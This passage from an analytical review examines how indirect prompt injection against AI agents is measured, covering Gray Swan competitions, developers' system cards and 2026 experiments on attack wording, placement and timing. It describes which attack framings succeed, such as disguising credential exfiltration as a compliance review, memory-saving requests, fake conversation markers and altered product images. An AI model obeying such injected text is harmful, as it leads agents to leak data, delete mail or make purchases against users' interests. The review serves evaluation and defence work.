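Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on the tool-call surface, 3.13% on computer use and 2.51% on coding. The published 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.2 percentage points either side. They are this narrow because there were so many attempts, but those attempts covered only eight to 18 scenarios per surface. A different set of eight computer-use scenarios could easily have produced a different rate.

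Two models departed from the overall order. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time with computer use and 8.9% with tool calls, and those on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1% and 0.6% of the time. Either model's tool-call rate would therefore understate the risk for a buyer who wants an agent to operate a browser. Three models could not process images and were not tested on computer use, so their overall rates cover an easier or harder set of scenarios than the other models' rates do.

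Dziemian and colleagues suggest coding was the safest surface because its scenarios came from transcripts of real coding agents, which may resemble the data developers use in safety training. If so, the more artificial scenarios on the other two surfaces could overstate how easy agents are to attack in practice. The coding goals may also have been harder to achieve.

### Attacks that work on other models

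An attacker usually doesn't know which model a stranger's agent runs on, so it matters how often attacks transfer, meaning that an attack developed against one model succeeds on another.

Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model in the competition and two more. Models that could not process images faced 2,449 of them. These are some of the results:

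| Target model | Share of the collected attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without thinking | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with thinking | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (not in the competition) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

All these rates are far above those from the competition because every attack in the collection had already worked at least once. The ranking of the models also changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable by a wide margin in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier did worse when every model faced the same attacks. Neither ranking is definitive, because the competition rates depend on what people chose to try against each model and the rerun rates depend on which attacks are in the collection.

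The collection contains 344 attacks that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Each model was also retested on the attacks that had already succeeded against it. For Opus, these made up about a third or more of the about 67 successful attacks, so attacks developed on other models succeeded against it less than 2% of the time.

Sorting the attacks by the model they had originally beaten reveals a strong asymmetry:

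| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten Opus, the most resistant model, worked about as well on the other models as on Opus. Attacks that had beaten the least resistant models hardly ever worked on the most resistant ones. Zou and colleagues had found the same tendency in ART, where related models also shared weaknesses.

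Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough to beat a weak model, while beating a well-trained one requires exploiting something fundamental about how models follow instructions. That is plausible, but the scenarios could account for part of the asymmetry. The attacks on Opus come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone beat it. If those scenarios were easy for attackers in general, attacks from them would do well against every model, regardless of their wording. Comparing only attacks from the same scenarios would separate the two explanations.

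Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants' behaviour may also have inflated the transfer rates. People who found an attack that worked on one model often adapted it for the next, so an attack listed under Opus may have first been developed against a different model.

Because of this asymmetry, attacks collected from weak or open models are a poor test of a strong one. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, choosing attacks that worked on none of the closed models. That makes them safe to release, but a low success rate against a leading model would be almost no evidence that the model is robust.

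### The same attack on the same model

Attacks did not always work a second time, even on the model where they first succeeded. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models and on some of the weakest models.

The judges saw each attack's result only once. An attack that works one time in ten will sometimes work on that one try and count as a success, while nine similar attacks count as failures. Over thousands of attempts these chance results roughly cancel out, so the attempt-level rates are fairly reliable. The scenario-level rates are less reliable, because one lucky success is enough for a scenario to count as broken. Some of Opus's 13 scenarios may have been broken by attacks that rarely work.

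Dziemian and colleagues recommend running each attack several times in future, which was impractical with so many attempts.

### Who took part, and under what conditions

The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. The rates therefore largely reflect what a few dozen skilled people could do, and another group might have produced different rates. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack.

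Gray Swan gave the models random names so that participants could not target a particular company. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates. GPT-5.1 joined only for the last round and received fewer attempts than the others. In ART, OpenAI's o3 also joined late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its rate.

Ten of the 13 models ran without thinking so that the comparison would be fair to models that lack it. Many people use these models with thinking enabled, and the competition provides little evidence of how they would have done with it. Kimi K2's two results suggest that thinking helps somewhat, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst even with thinking enabled. ART's evidence was also mixed. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant, but longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini.

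The competition did not cover safeguards, so Gray Swan asked companies to switch off the filters that some of them normally apply. The rates therefore measure how susceptible the models are, not the products built on them.

The prizes influenced what people attacked. In ART, Gray Swan put US$86,000 of the US$171,800 in prize money into leaderboards for the total number of successes, which rewarded reusing one good attack as widely as possible. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's prize fund came to less than US$5 per successful attack. A criminal has different incentives, with no reason to fool 13 models into marking an email as read, but might spend weeks on one agent with access to a company's bank account. It is unclear whether this difference makes the competition success rates higher or lower than those criminals would achieve.

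The organisers had a stake in the results. Anthropic, whose models performed best, proposed the competition and advised on its design, and employees of OpenAI and Meta co-authored the paper on the results. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring for agents. The random names and the program that checked the agents' actions limit how much these interests could have affected the ranking. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI also took part in the work, and both received the complete data.

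Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open models to train against. Gray Swan withholds the rest so that they remain a fair test of later models. It planned to hold competitions every quarter with new scenarios. The series later produced a smaller benchmark of 28 scenarios.

A much larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened in October 2026 with US$300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models. In 2024, the Arena's best attacker was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for it, and skilled participants could usually break even the strongest chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill. If good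 attackers become scarce, success rates in public competitions could fall even when the models have not improved.

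## November 2025 to July 2026: developers publish rates by attempt, surface and safeguard

Gray Swan's competitions also supplied material for system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published in August, had one short section on prompt injection, under computer use. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covered tool calls, coding, desktops and browsers. It gave success rates for single and repeated attempts, and compared the model with and without safeguards on desktops and browsers.

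Over the next eight months Anthropic changed at least one of these tests with almost every new card. By July 2026 it had used the following:

| Test | Surface | Source of the attacks | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART benchmark | Tool calls | Participants in the 2025 competition | 19 | Up to 100 |
| Shade | Coding | Automated attacker | 40 | 200 |
| Shade | Desktop | Automated attacker | 14 | 200 |
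| Browser test, November 2025 | Browser | Automated attacker | – | 100 |
| Browser test, February 2026 | Browser | Automated attacker | 389 | 10 |
| Browser test, from May 2026 | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 129 | 10 |
| Live bug bounty, May and June 2026 | Three surfaces each time | People attacking the new model | 12, then 11 | No fixed number |

### One, ten and a hundred attempts

Gray Swan runs the ART benchmark itself. It selected attacks submitted in the competition that worked on several models, and measured how likely an attacker is to succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder reports success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates of up to 92%.

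These figures almost certainly include direct attacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic published one chart for indirect attacks and another for all attack types combined. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts for Opus 4.5 on indirect attacks alone. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors in the meantime, but the corrections are unlikely to explain a drop from 63%. Quoting 63% as the rate for indirect injection probably overstates it nearly fourfold.

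The combined figures are still useful for seeing what repetition does. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the attacker's chances would be:

*success within 10 attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 = 1 − 0.62 = 38%*

*success within 100 attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 = 1 − 0.01 = 99%*

The first result is close to the reported 33.6%, but the second is far above the reported 63%. This is probably because the model's weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios, as in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Suppose that 37 out of every 100 scenarios can't be broken, and that each attempt on the other 63 has a 7.5% chance of success. The average chance is still 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7%. Ten attempts on each scenario would break 34% of them. A hundred attempts on each would break nearly all of the 63 weak ones and none of the rest, which gives about 63%.

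This invented mixture matches the reported rates almost exactly. The real mixture is surely more varied, with some scenarios where an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but the reported rates could not have occurred if attacks had the same chance of success in every scenario.

Opus 4.5's results on other tests, all without safeguards, show even stronger concentration:

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if all chances were equal | Reported |
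|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, all attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| ART, all attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Browser, February 2026, with thinking | 6.4% | 10 | 48% | 18.8% |
| Shade, coding, without thinking | 0.7% | 200 | about 75% | 17.5% |
| Shade, desktop, first attacker, without thinking | 0.71% | 200 | 76% | 28.6% |

Among the scenarios where at least one attack succeeded, about a third of attempts succeeded in the browser scenarios and about 4% in the coding ones. Someone whose daily work resembles one of the vulnerable browser scenarios therefore faces a much higher risk than the 6.4% average, while most other users face a lower one. Developers also can't work out from a single-attempt rate what a persistent attacker could achieve, so they have to measure that separately.

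The ART results for indirect attacks rest on only 19 scenarios, each worth 5.3 percentage points. Within 100 attempts, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 21.7% of cases when the model reasoned before answering and 14.8% when it didn't. Anthropic found this surprising, since reasoning had made earlier Claude models more resistant. But the difference is little more than one scenario, so it may not mean much. Anthropic was still investigating the cause when it published the card, but it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses, which limited what it could learn.

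### Shade, an attacker that learns on older models

Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human red-teamers. In Anthropic's tests, it gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reports both attempt-level and scenario-level rates.

Some of the cards misleadingly label the attempt-level rate "1 attempt". The rate must be an average over many attempts, because a single try at each of the 14 desktop scenarios could only produce multiples of 7.1%, and the published rates include 17.8% and 9.7%. In later cards, Anthropic prints the same numbers under the heading "Attempts". If Shade improves over successive attempts, its first attempt at a scenario will succeed less often than the average.

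By May 2026, the standard version of Shade could no longer find any successful coding attacks on Anthropic's latest models. According to the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. They then ran this version on newer models in the same 40 scenarios it had trained on.

The attacker has practised on the test scenarios, an advantage that a real attacker would rarely have. But the test attacker learned to beat older models, and in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks that had beaten weak models seldom worked on the strongest ones. A low rate for a new model may therefore partly reflect the attacker's training against older models.

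The method also exaggerates progress between generations, because the older models face an attacker trained on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 warns that Sonnet 4.6's coding result isn't directly comparable for this reason. A fair comparison would require training Shade against each new model for the same length of time. On desktops, Anthropic does let the attacker optimise directly against the test cases.

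### Opus 4.6: 0% in coding and 78.6% on a desktop

Opus 4.6 produced the most widely quoted contrast between surfaces:

| Opus 4.6 with thinking | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |

The desktop and coding tests used different attacks. The first desktop attacker had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with thinking, so Anthropic obtained a stronger one from Gray Swan. The coding test didn't get a stronger attacker until May. VentureBeat, however, describes the results as the same attack moved from one surface to the other, and concludes that agents are safest in narrow, constrained settings.

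Anthropic also gives Opus 4.6's results against the first desktop attacker. Together with the rates from the Opus 4.5 card, they show how much the attacker matters:

| Desktop test, no safeguards | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, without thinking | 0.29% | 7.1% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
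| Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, without thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% | 35.4% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 14.2% | 85.7% | 41.8% | 92.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, without thinking | 28.4% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 92.9% |

Attacks on Opus 4.5 with thinking succeeded in no scenarios at first and in 11 of 14 three months later, although the model had not changed. The first attacker would have had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with thinking on both surfaces, so the results would have shown no contrast between them.

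In the last two rows, thinking halved Sonnet 4.5's attempt-level rate against the first attacker but more than doubled it against the second. Without thinking, Sonnet 4.5 resisted the supposedly stronger attacker better than the other one. A general claim that thinking protects models, or that one attacker is stronger than another, can therefore be wrong for a particular model.

The tests from November 2025 allow a somewhat fairer comparison of surfaces, because they used attackers of the same generation. Attacks on Opus 4.5 without thinking or safeguards succeeded in 0.7% of coding attempts and 0.71% of desktop attempts. The scenario-level rates differed more, at 17.5% for coding and 28.6% for desktop, but the desktop rate represents successful attacks in only four scenarios.

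The surfaces rank differently in other tests. In the June 2026 bug bounty, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded most often in coding, at 3.3%, and least often on desktops, at 0.45%. In Gray Swan's earlier competition, coding was the safest surface. An agent can be weaker on one surface than another, but these tests don't support a general ranking, because the scenarios and attackers change along with the surface.

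Anthropic thinks real-world rates would probably be lower than those in the stronger desktop test, because the test's scenarios are simple, the agent can always find the injection, and the attacker has been optimised against Claude. This seems right about the level of the rates, but it doesn't make the earlier 0% more informative.

Safeguards may do little against a persistent attacker. In the desktop results, adding them to Opus 4.6 cut the attempt-level rate by almost half but the scenario-level rate by only about a quarter. Suppose a safeguard halves each attempt's chance of success in every scenario. It would help against persistence mainly in scenarios that were already hard to break. If the chance per attempt drops from 10% to 5%, an attacker with 200 attempts is still virtually certain to succeed. If it drops from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of success within 200 attempts falls from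 18% to 10%.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's browser tests began with the pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. The security site Red Hot Cyber reports that the pilot used 123 test cases in 29 scenarios. In one, an email told the agent to delete messages as part of an inbox clean-up, and the agent deleted them. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time at first and 11.2% after Anthropic added protections, such as asking the user to confirm purchases.

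For the November 2025 test, Anthropic built an automated "best-of-N" attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. The test has four steps:

1. The attacker places an injection in a web page that the agent may visit during its task.
2. The agent works through the task, seeing pages as screenshots or as text.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, decides whether the attack succeeded.
4. The attacker tries again, up to 100 times in each environment.

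Anthropic divides the number of successful attacks by the number the agent encountered, because some models navigate differently and never reach the injection. This removes one of the distortions in WASP and RedTeamCUA, where a less capable agent could look secure. According to Anthropic, the judge misses almost no successful attacks but sometimes reports one that didn't happen, so the rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

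Anthropic published these results when it opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

The improved safeguards made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with them did much better than Opus 4.5 without them. The improved safeguards include classifiers that scan web content for hidden commands and adjust Claude's behaviour when they find one. The original safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, even though the protections in the pilot had halved the attack success rate. The two sets of protections were probably much the same, in which case the best-of-N attacker had found attacks that got past them.

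Anthropic also trains Claude on injections in simulated web pages, so a test with similar pages and techniques could make the model look more resistant than it is. Anthropic calls the remaining 1% a meaningful risk.

The February 2026 version had 389 scenarios with ten attacks each, and a program replaced the model judge. With thinking on and no safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 18.8% of scenarios against Opus 4.5 and 2.1% against Opus 4.6. Of the individual attempts, 6.4% and 0.29% succeeded, respectively.

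With safeguards, the differences between models became tiny. Attacks broke three scenarios (0.77%) on Opus 4.6 with the latest safeguards and four (1.03%) on Opus 4.5 with the previous ones, which Anthropic presents as progress. The previous safeguards did slightly better on Opus 4.6, where attacks broke only one scenario. Anthropic still had a good reason to switch, because the latest safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use, an improvement that attack success rates don't measure.

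By May, the newest models had reached almost zero on this test as well. Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to develop attacks against Opus 4.7 in more complex web environments, then selected 129 of these environments, all kept out of the tested models' training. It also ran the attacks on other models, but acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to those models. Any comparison puts Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage, because the red-teamers developed the attacks against it.

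The new attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking and no safeguards. With safeguards, the rate was 23.6% in the May card and 1.16% in the Sonnet 5 card a month later. Anthropic had introduced newer safeguards between the two cards, but the model and its rate without safeguards stayed the same. Someone who knows only that Sonnet 4.6 was tested "with safeguards" can't tell which rate applies.

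Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports tests in the same 129 environments, but with the models running in the harness of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. The results for older models are identical to those in the June card, so either the earlier test had already used this harness or Anthropic did not rerun those models. The column without safeguards is meant to isolate the model's own resistance. It does not describe a product that customers can use, because Cowork always has some safeguards.

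### The live bug bounty

A test built on attacks against older models can miss the weaknesses of a new one. In May 2026, Anthropic and Gray Swan began paying skilled attackers to target new models directly. The second of these bug bounties, described in the Sonnet 5 card, lasted a week and had 11 new scenarios: four with tool calls, four in coding and three on a desktop. The participants didn't know which models they were attacking. Each could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model.

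Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.19% of attempts, and the highest rate for any model was 14.29%. The Claude models ran with a high level of thinking and without product safeguards. Other companies' models ran as their developers normally offer them, possibly with safeguards, so the conditions probably favoured Anthropic's competitors.

Attackers in the bounty can read the new model's responses and abandon an approach that isn't working, whereas Shade starts with coding attacks developed on older models. The bounty's scenarios were also new, while Anthropic has used the same 40 coding scenarios for several models. The word "live" refers only to the attackers. The agents worked in scenarios prepared for the contest, with no real users or accounts.

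The limit of one success lowers the measured rates even if the models are no more robust. Suppose a participant makes 49 failed attempts and then finds an attack that works every time. In the bounty, this counts as one success in 50 attempts, or 2%. In Gray Swan's earlier competitions, the participant could have reworded the attack slightly and used it another 50 times, raising the rate to about 50%. The limit makes the bounty a better measure of how hard it is to find a first working attack, but its rates can't be compared with those from the earlier competitions.

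Anthropic calls the results a lower bound on how well its deployed systems would resist attack, because products have additional protections. That is probably true for the same attacks in the same scenarios, but a product connected to a user's mail, files and browser gives attackers far more places to put malicious instructions than the 11 prepared scenarios do.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta published

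Other developers disclosed much less about indirect injection. VentureBeat compared the Opus 4.6 card with the equivalent documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Only Anthropic had published attack success rates for separate surfaces, for repeated attempts, and with and without safeguards. Adding Meta's results and OpenAI's later ones gives this comparison:

| Developer | Surfaces | Unit | Absolute figures? | Repeated attempts? |
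|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool calls, coding, desktop, browser | Share of attempts and of scenarios in which attacks succeed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Connectors, later also function calls | Score out of 1, higher is better | Yes | None for GPT-5.2 |
| Google, for Gemini 3 | No breakdown | Improvement over earlier models | No | No |
| Meta, for Llama | Tool calls, in AgentDojo | Share of attacks that succeed | Yes | No |

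OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.963 for attacks through connectors, which link it to outside services such as email. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi compares this with 0.971 for GPT-5.2 and 0.998 for GPT-5.4, and objects that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what it is measuring. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the attack success rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5.

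The blogger also argues that 99.8% is too high for a realistic test. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic's scores of 0% turned out to depend on weak attackers. GPT-5.5 did much worse on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which replays 1,130 attacks from a later competition. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.8% chance of success.

OpenAI devotes less than a page of the GPT-5.6 system card to prompt injection. The security company NeuralTrust reports that the largest version, Sol, scored 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on function calls, which let programmers give a model their own tools. A developer who saw only the connector score might think the problem was solved. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* therefore recommends testing both the model and the routes by which outside text reaches it, such as file uploads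 and browsing.

Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and reported greater resistance to injection without saying how often attacks succeed. A drop from 80% to 40% and a drop from 2% to 1% would both halve the success rate, but many companies might trust an agent with their email only after the second. Shi and colleagues had published absolute figures for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, so Google could have done the same for Gemini 3.

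Meta's figures for its Llama software come from AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The attack success rate was 17.6% without safeguards and 1.75% with several of Meta's safeguards combined. These are absolute rates on a public benchmark, so outsiders can check them more easily than Anthropic's. But the attacks were fixed, and many defences looked strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively.

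These numbers cannot be used to rank the four companies. Meta's 1.75%, OpenAI's 3.7% and Anthropic's 78.6% come from different attackers, surfaces and numbers of attempts, and Anthropic's figure is a scenario-level rate.

### A developer's choice of test

A company that tests its own model decides how strong the attacker is, how many attempts the attacker gets and when to replace the test. It also has an interest in the result. An easy test produces a low attack success rate, and few customers have enough information to tell that the test was easy.

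Publishing results from a hard test can damage a company's reputation. Anthropic's 78.6% became a headline figure because Anthropic had used a stronger attacker and published the result. It could have reported 0% for Opus 4.6 with thinking if it had kept the old attacker. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask every supplier for rates by surface and for repeated attempts. This would reduce the damage, but only if buyers also ask how the supplier developed the attacks.

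Anthropic's record gives some reason to trust its reporting. It published the poor desktop results and the unexplained effect of thinking on ART results, and disclosed that Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 on several tests. Most of its changes to the tests made them harder, typically after its models had approached 0%.

Changes to the tests still make it difficult to follow progress over time. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting direct attacks on the ART benchmark, on the grounds that they involve a malicious user and not a third party. By July it had replaced ART with the newer Gray Swan benchmark, which measures attack success within 15 attempts instead of 100. The attackers used in the coding and desktop tests changed at different times, and the browser test's scenarios, judge and number of attempts also changed. For many models, the only sound comparisons are between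 rows of the same table.

The tests are not independent, although outside involvement helps. Gray Swan runs ART and supplies Shade, and it works for the developers whose models it tests. The browser tests are Anthropic's own. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic, under time pressure, also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model. Anthropic judged the risk of the model tampering with its own evaluation to be small, but an ordinary programming mistake could also have affected the results.

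A developer also chooses when to publish. Anthropic was still setting up Opus 5's bug bounty when it released the model in July 2026. At release, customers therefore had results from automated attackers and from attacks people had developed on other models, but none from people attacking Opus 5 in a bounty.

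## 2026: experiments on the wording, placement and timing of attacks

A published rate also depends on how the attack is written and where and when the agent reads it. Someone who wants the office worker's agent to forward a contract can word the instruction as an order, a polite request or a step in a company procedure. The text can look like part of the email or like a message from the mail software. It can appear at the top or the bottom, and the agent can read it in the first message or the eighth. Five wordings, four formats, two positions and two moments would make 80 versions of an attack with the same goal. Most tests use only a few versions and report one average per model, which hides how much the results differ between versions.

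### Changing one thing at a time

To isolate the effect of one factor, researchers have to hold the others fixed. If attacks in calendar invitations succeed more often than attacks in emails, the reason could be the placement or that the invitation attacks were better written. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* controls for the wording by putting identical text in a tool's description, which the agent receives with its list of tools, and in the data that the tool returns. The user task, the attacker's goal and the check for success also stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the placement.

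*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) applies this method to timing. It runs 20 scenarios in one harness and varies which tool call returns the injection, so the agent encounters it earlier or later. Other runs vary the framing of the attack or the number of turns the agent may take. The judge is crude, since it only looks for a particular string in calls to tools such as the one that sends email, but every run uses the same check.

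*A 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection* compares two versions of an attack that differ only in framing. Both contain the same request to send a credential to an outside address, but one looks like an obvious trap and the other presents the request as part of a routine compliance review. Salbego (2026) calls this kind of method "isolated-variable" in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, an article based on a study of 14 models.

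Changing one factor at a time can miss interactions between factors. Placing an attack late might make a polite request succeed more often and a command less often, and an experiment that moves only the command would not show this. Testing all 80 versions in 20 scenarios, three times each, would take 4,800 runs per model.

### Wording, format and position

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested two factors together. Its attacks try to make an agent store the attacker's text in its long-term memory, where it could influence later conversations. The experiment combined five wordings with four formats and ran each combination 30 times on three models. These are the success rates for each wording, averaged over the formats:

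| Wording of the request | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to save | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent command | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Request to remember | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Brief note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Indirect hint | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The format made little difference, but GPT-5.4 ranged from almost certain failure to almost complete resistance depending on the wording. A test that used only the last two wordings would have suggested that all three models were fairly safe. Those wordings may have failed because the models didn't realise they were supposed to save anything, which would be little evidence of resistance.

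Format can matter more for other attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five fixed attacks on Llama 3.1 8B in AgentDojo. One that imitated the markers separating speakers in a conversation succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 7–13% for the other four.

The effect of an injection's position also varies. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) studied models that rank search results. These models are not agents, but they also read text written by outsiders. When the model chose from a set of documents, injections at the end often did 10–20 percentage points better than injections at the start, depending on the model family and the attack. When the model compared only two documents at a time, position hardly mattered.

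### StakeBench: similar goals, matching cues and the starting point

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench, a benchmark set in a working copy of an online shop. The attacker can write product reviews, choose their star ratings and edit a seller's product details, but can't control the rest of the site. The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across these four combinations, indirect attacks succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs.

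Wang and colleagues then varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled what the user wanted. They started with attacks that try to make the agent buy a particular product:

| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse: attack succeeded | BrowserUse: user task disrupted | NanoBrowser: attack succeeded | NanoBrowser: user task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a product in the category the user wanted | 70.8% | 12.5% | 79.2% | 8.3% |
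| Buy a product in another category | 30.6% | 9.7% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 48.6% |

Moving the product to another category cut the success rate by more than half on both agents. The attackers' goals also resembled the user tasks in Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and this result suggests that the resemblance helped the participants considerably. The attacks that worked best in this experiment were probably among the least harmful to the user, who might still end up with an acceptable product, but they would harm the seller who lost the sale.

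The last row is harder to interpret because it changes the action as well as its similarity to the user task, and the new action may be more difficult to carry out. BrowserUse also looped or navigated erratically in 26.4% of these runs, compared with about 10% in the other two rows. Some of the drop to 5.6% may therefore be due to the agent getting stuck.

A second experiment tested whether agents notice contradictions. A malicious review tried to get an order cancelled, and the researchers paired it with a star rating that either matched its negative tone or contradicted it:

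| Model | Matching rating | Contradictory rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.1% | 86.1% |

GPT-5 was much less likely to obey when the rating didn't fit, while Gemini obeyed just as often. Wang and colleagues point out that this gives users no lasting protection, because the attacker chooses both the rating and the review. But a test that carelessly mismatched the attack and its surroundings would make GPT-5 look far safer than it is, and would widen the gap between the two models from 31 to 67 percentage points.

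The third experiment changed where in the task BrowserUse started. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent began at the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it began directly at the injected text. The records of the runs suggest that the rate was lower from the home page because agents sometimes failed before they reached the injection. If they were equally likely to obey once they got there, about 73% of them must have reached it (70.8 ÷ 97.2). The experiment therefore measures navigation more than it measures whether agents resist injections better after a long stretch of ordinary work.

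Wang and colleagues infer that their published rates are a lower bound for more capable agents, because those agents would reach the injection more often. This holds only if more capable agents are no better at recognising attacks, but on RedTeamCUA, Claude Opus 4.6 was better at this than the earlier Claude models.

Attackers can also use pictures. Wang and colleagues offered agents three pack sizes of the same soft drink and added false promotional claims to the image of the least popular one, leaving all text unchanged. The share of agents choosing that pack rose from 10% to 76.7%, but was only 23.3% when the altered image appeared next to a low star rating. The attack resembles ordinary deceptive advertising, and a strict definition of injection might exclude it because the image seems to mislead the agent more than instruct it.

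All these experiments took place in one shop, with three runs per case in the main test. They are good evidence that the factors matter, but the exact rates would probably differ elsewhere.

### INFUSE: text that waits in a file and text that appears as a program runs

An agent with a command line reads two main kinds of outside text. Some exists before the agent starts, in a file or in the project's settings or history. The rest appears only when a program runs, such as output or an error message. An agent might trust the second kind more because its own command produced the text.

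*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that can test this. It has 56 handwritten attacks and 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, installing software and organising files. The agent issues one command per turn inside an isolated container, and the harness labels everything the agent reads as one of 12 types. Some types cover text that was in place before the run, and others cover text produced during it. Across 26,220 runs of 19 models without defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, as scored by a model judge. However, the paper doesn't report separate rates for the two kinds of text, so INFUSE has not yet shown which kind agents trust more.

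The paper lists a "stress-test variance generator" among the benchmark's five components. The software can plant an attack in one place or several, once or persistently, and in plain words or with characters added by gradient search, but the results don't show how much any of these options changes the success rate. Position within the text also varied little. Of the 56 attacks, 50 went at the end, five went at the start, none went in the middle, and one replaced the text entirely.

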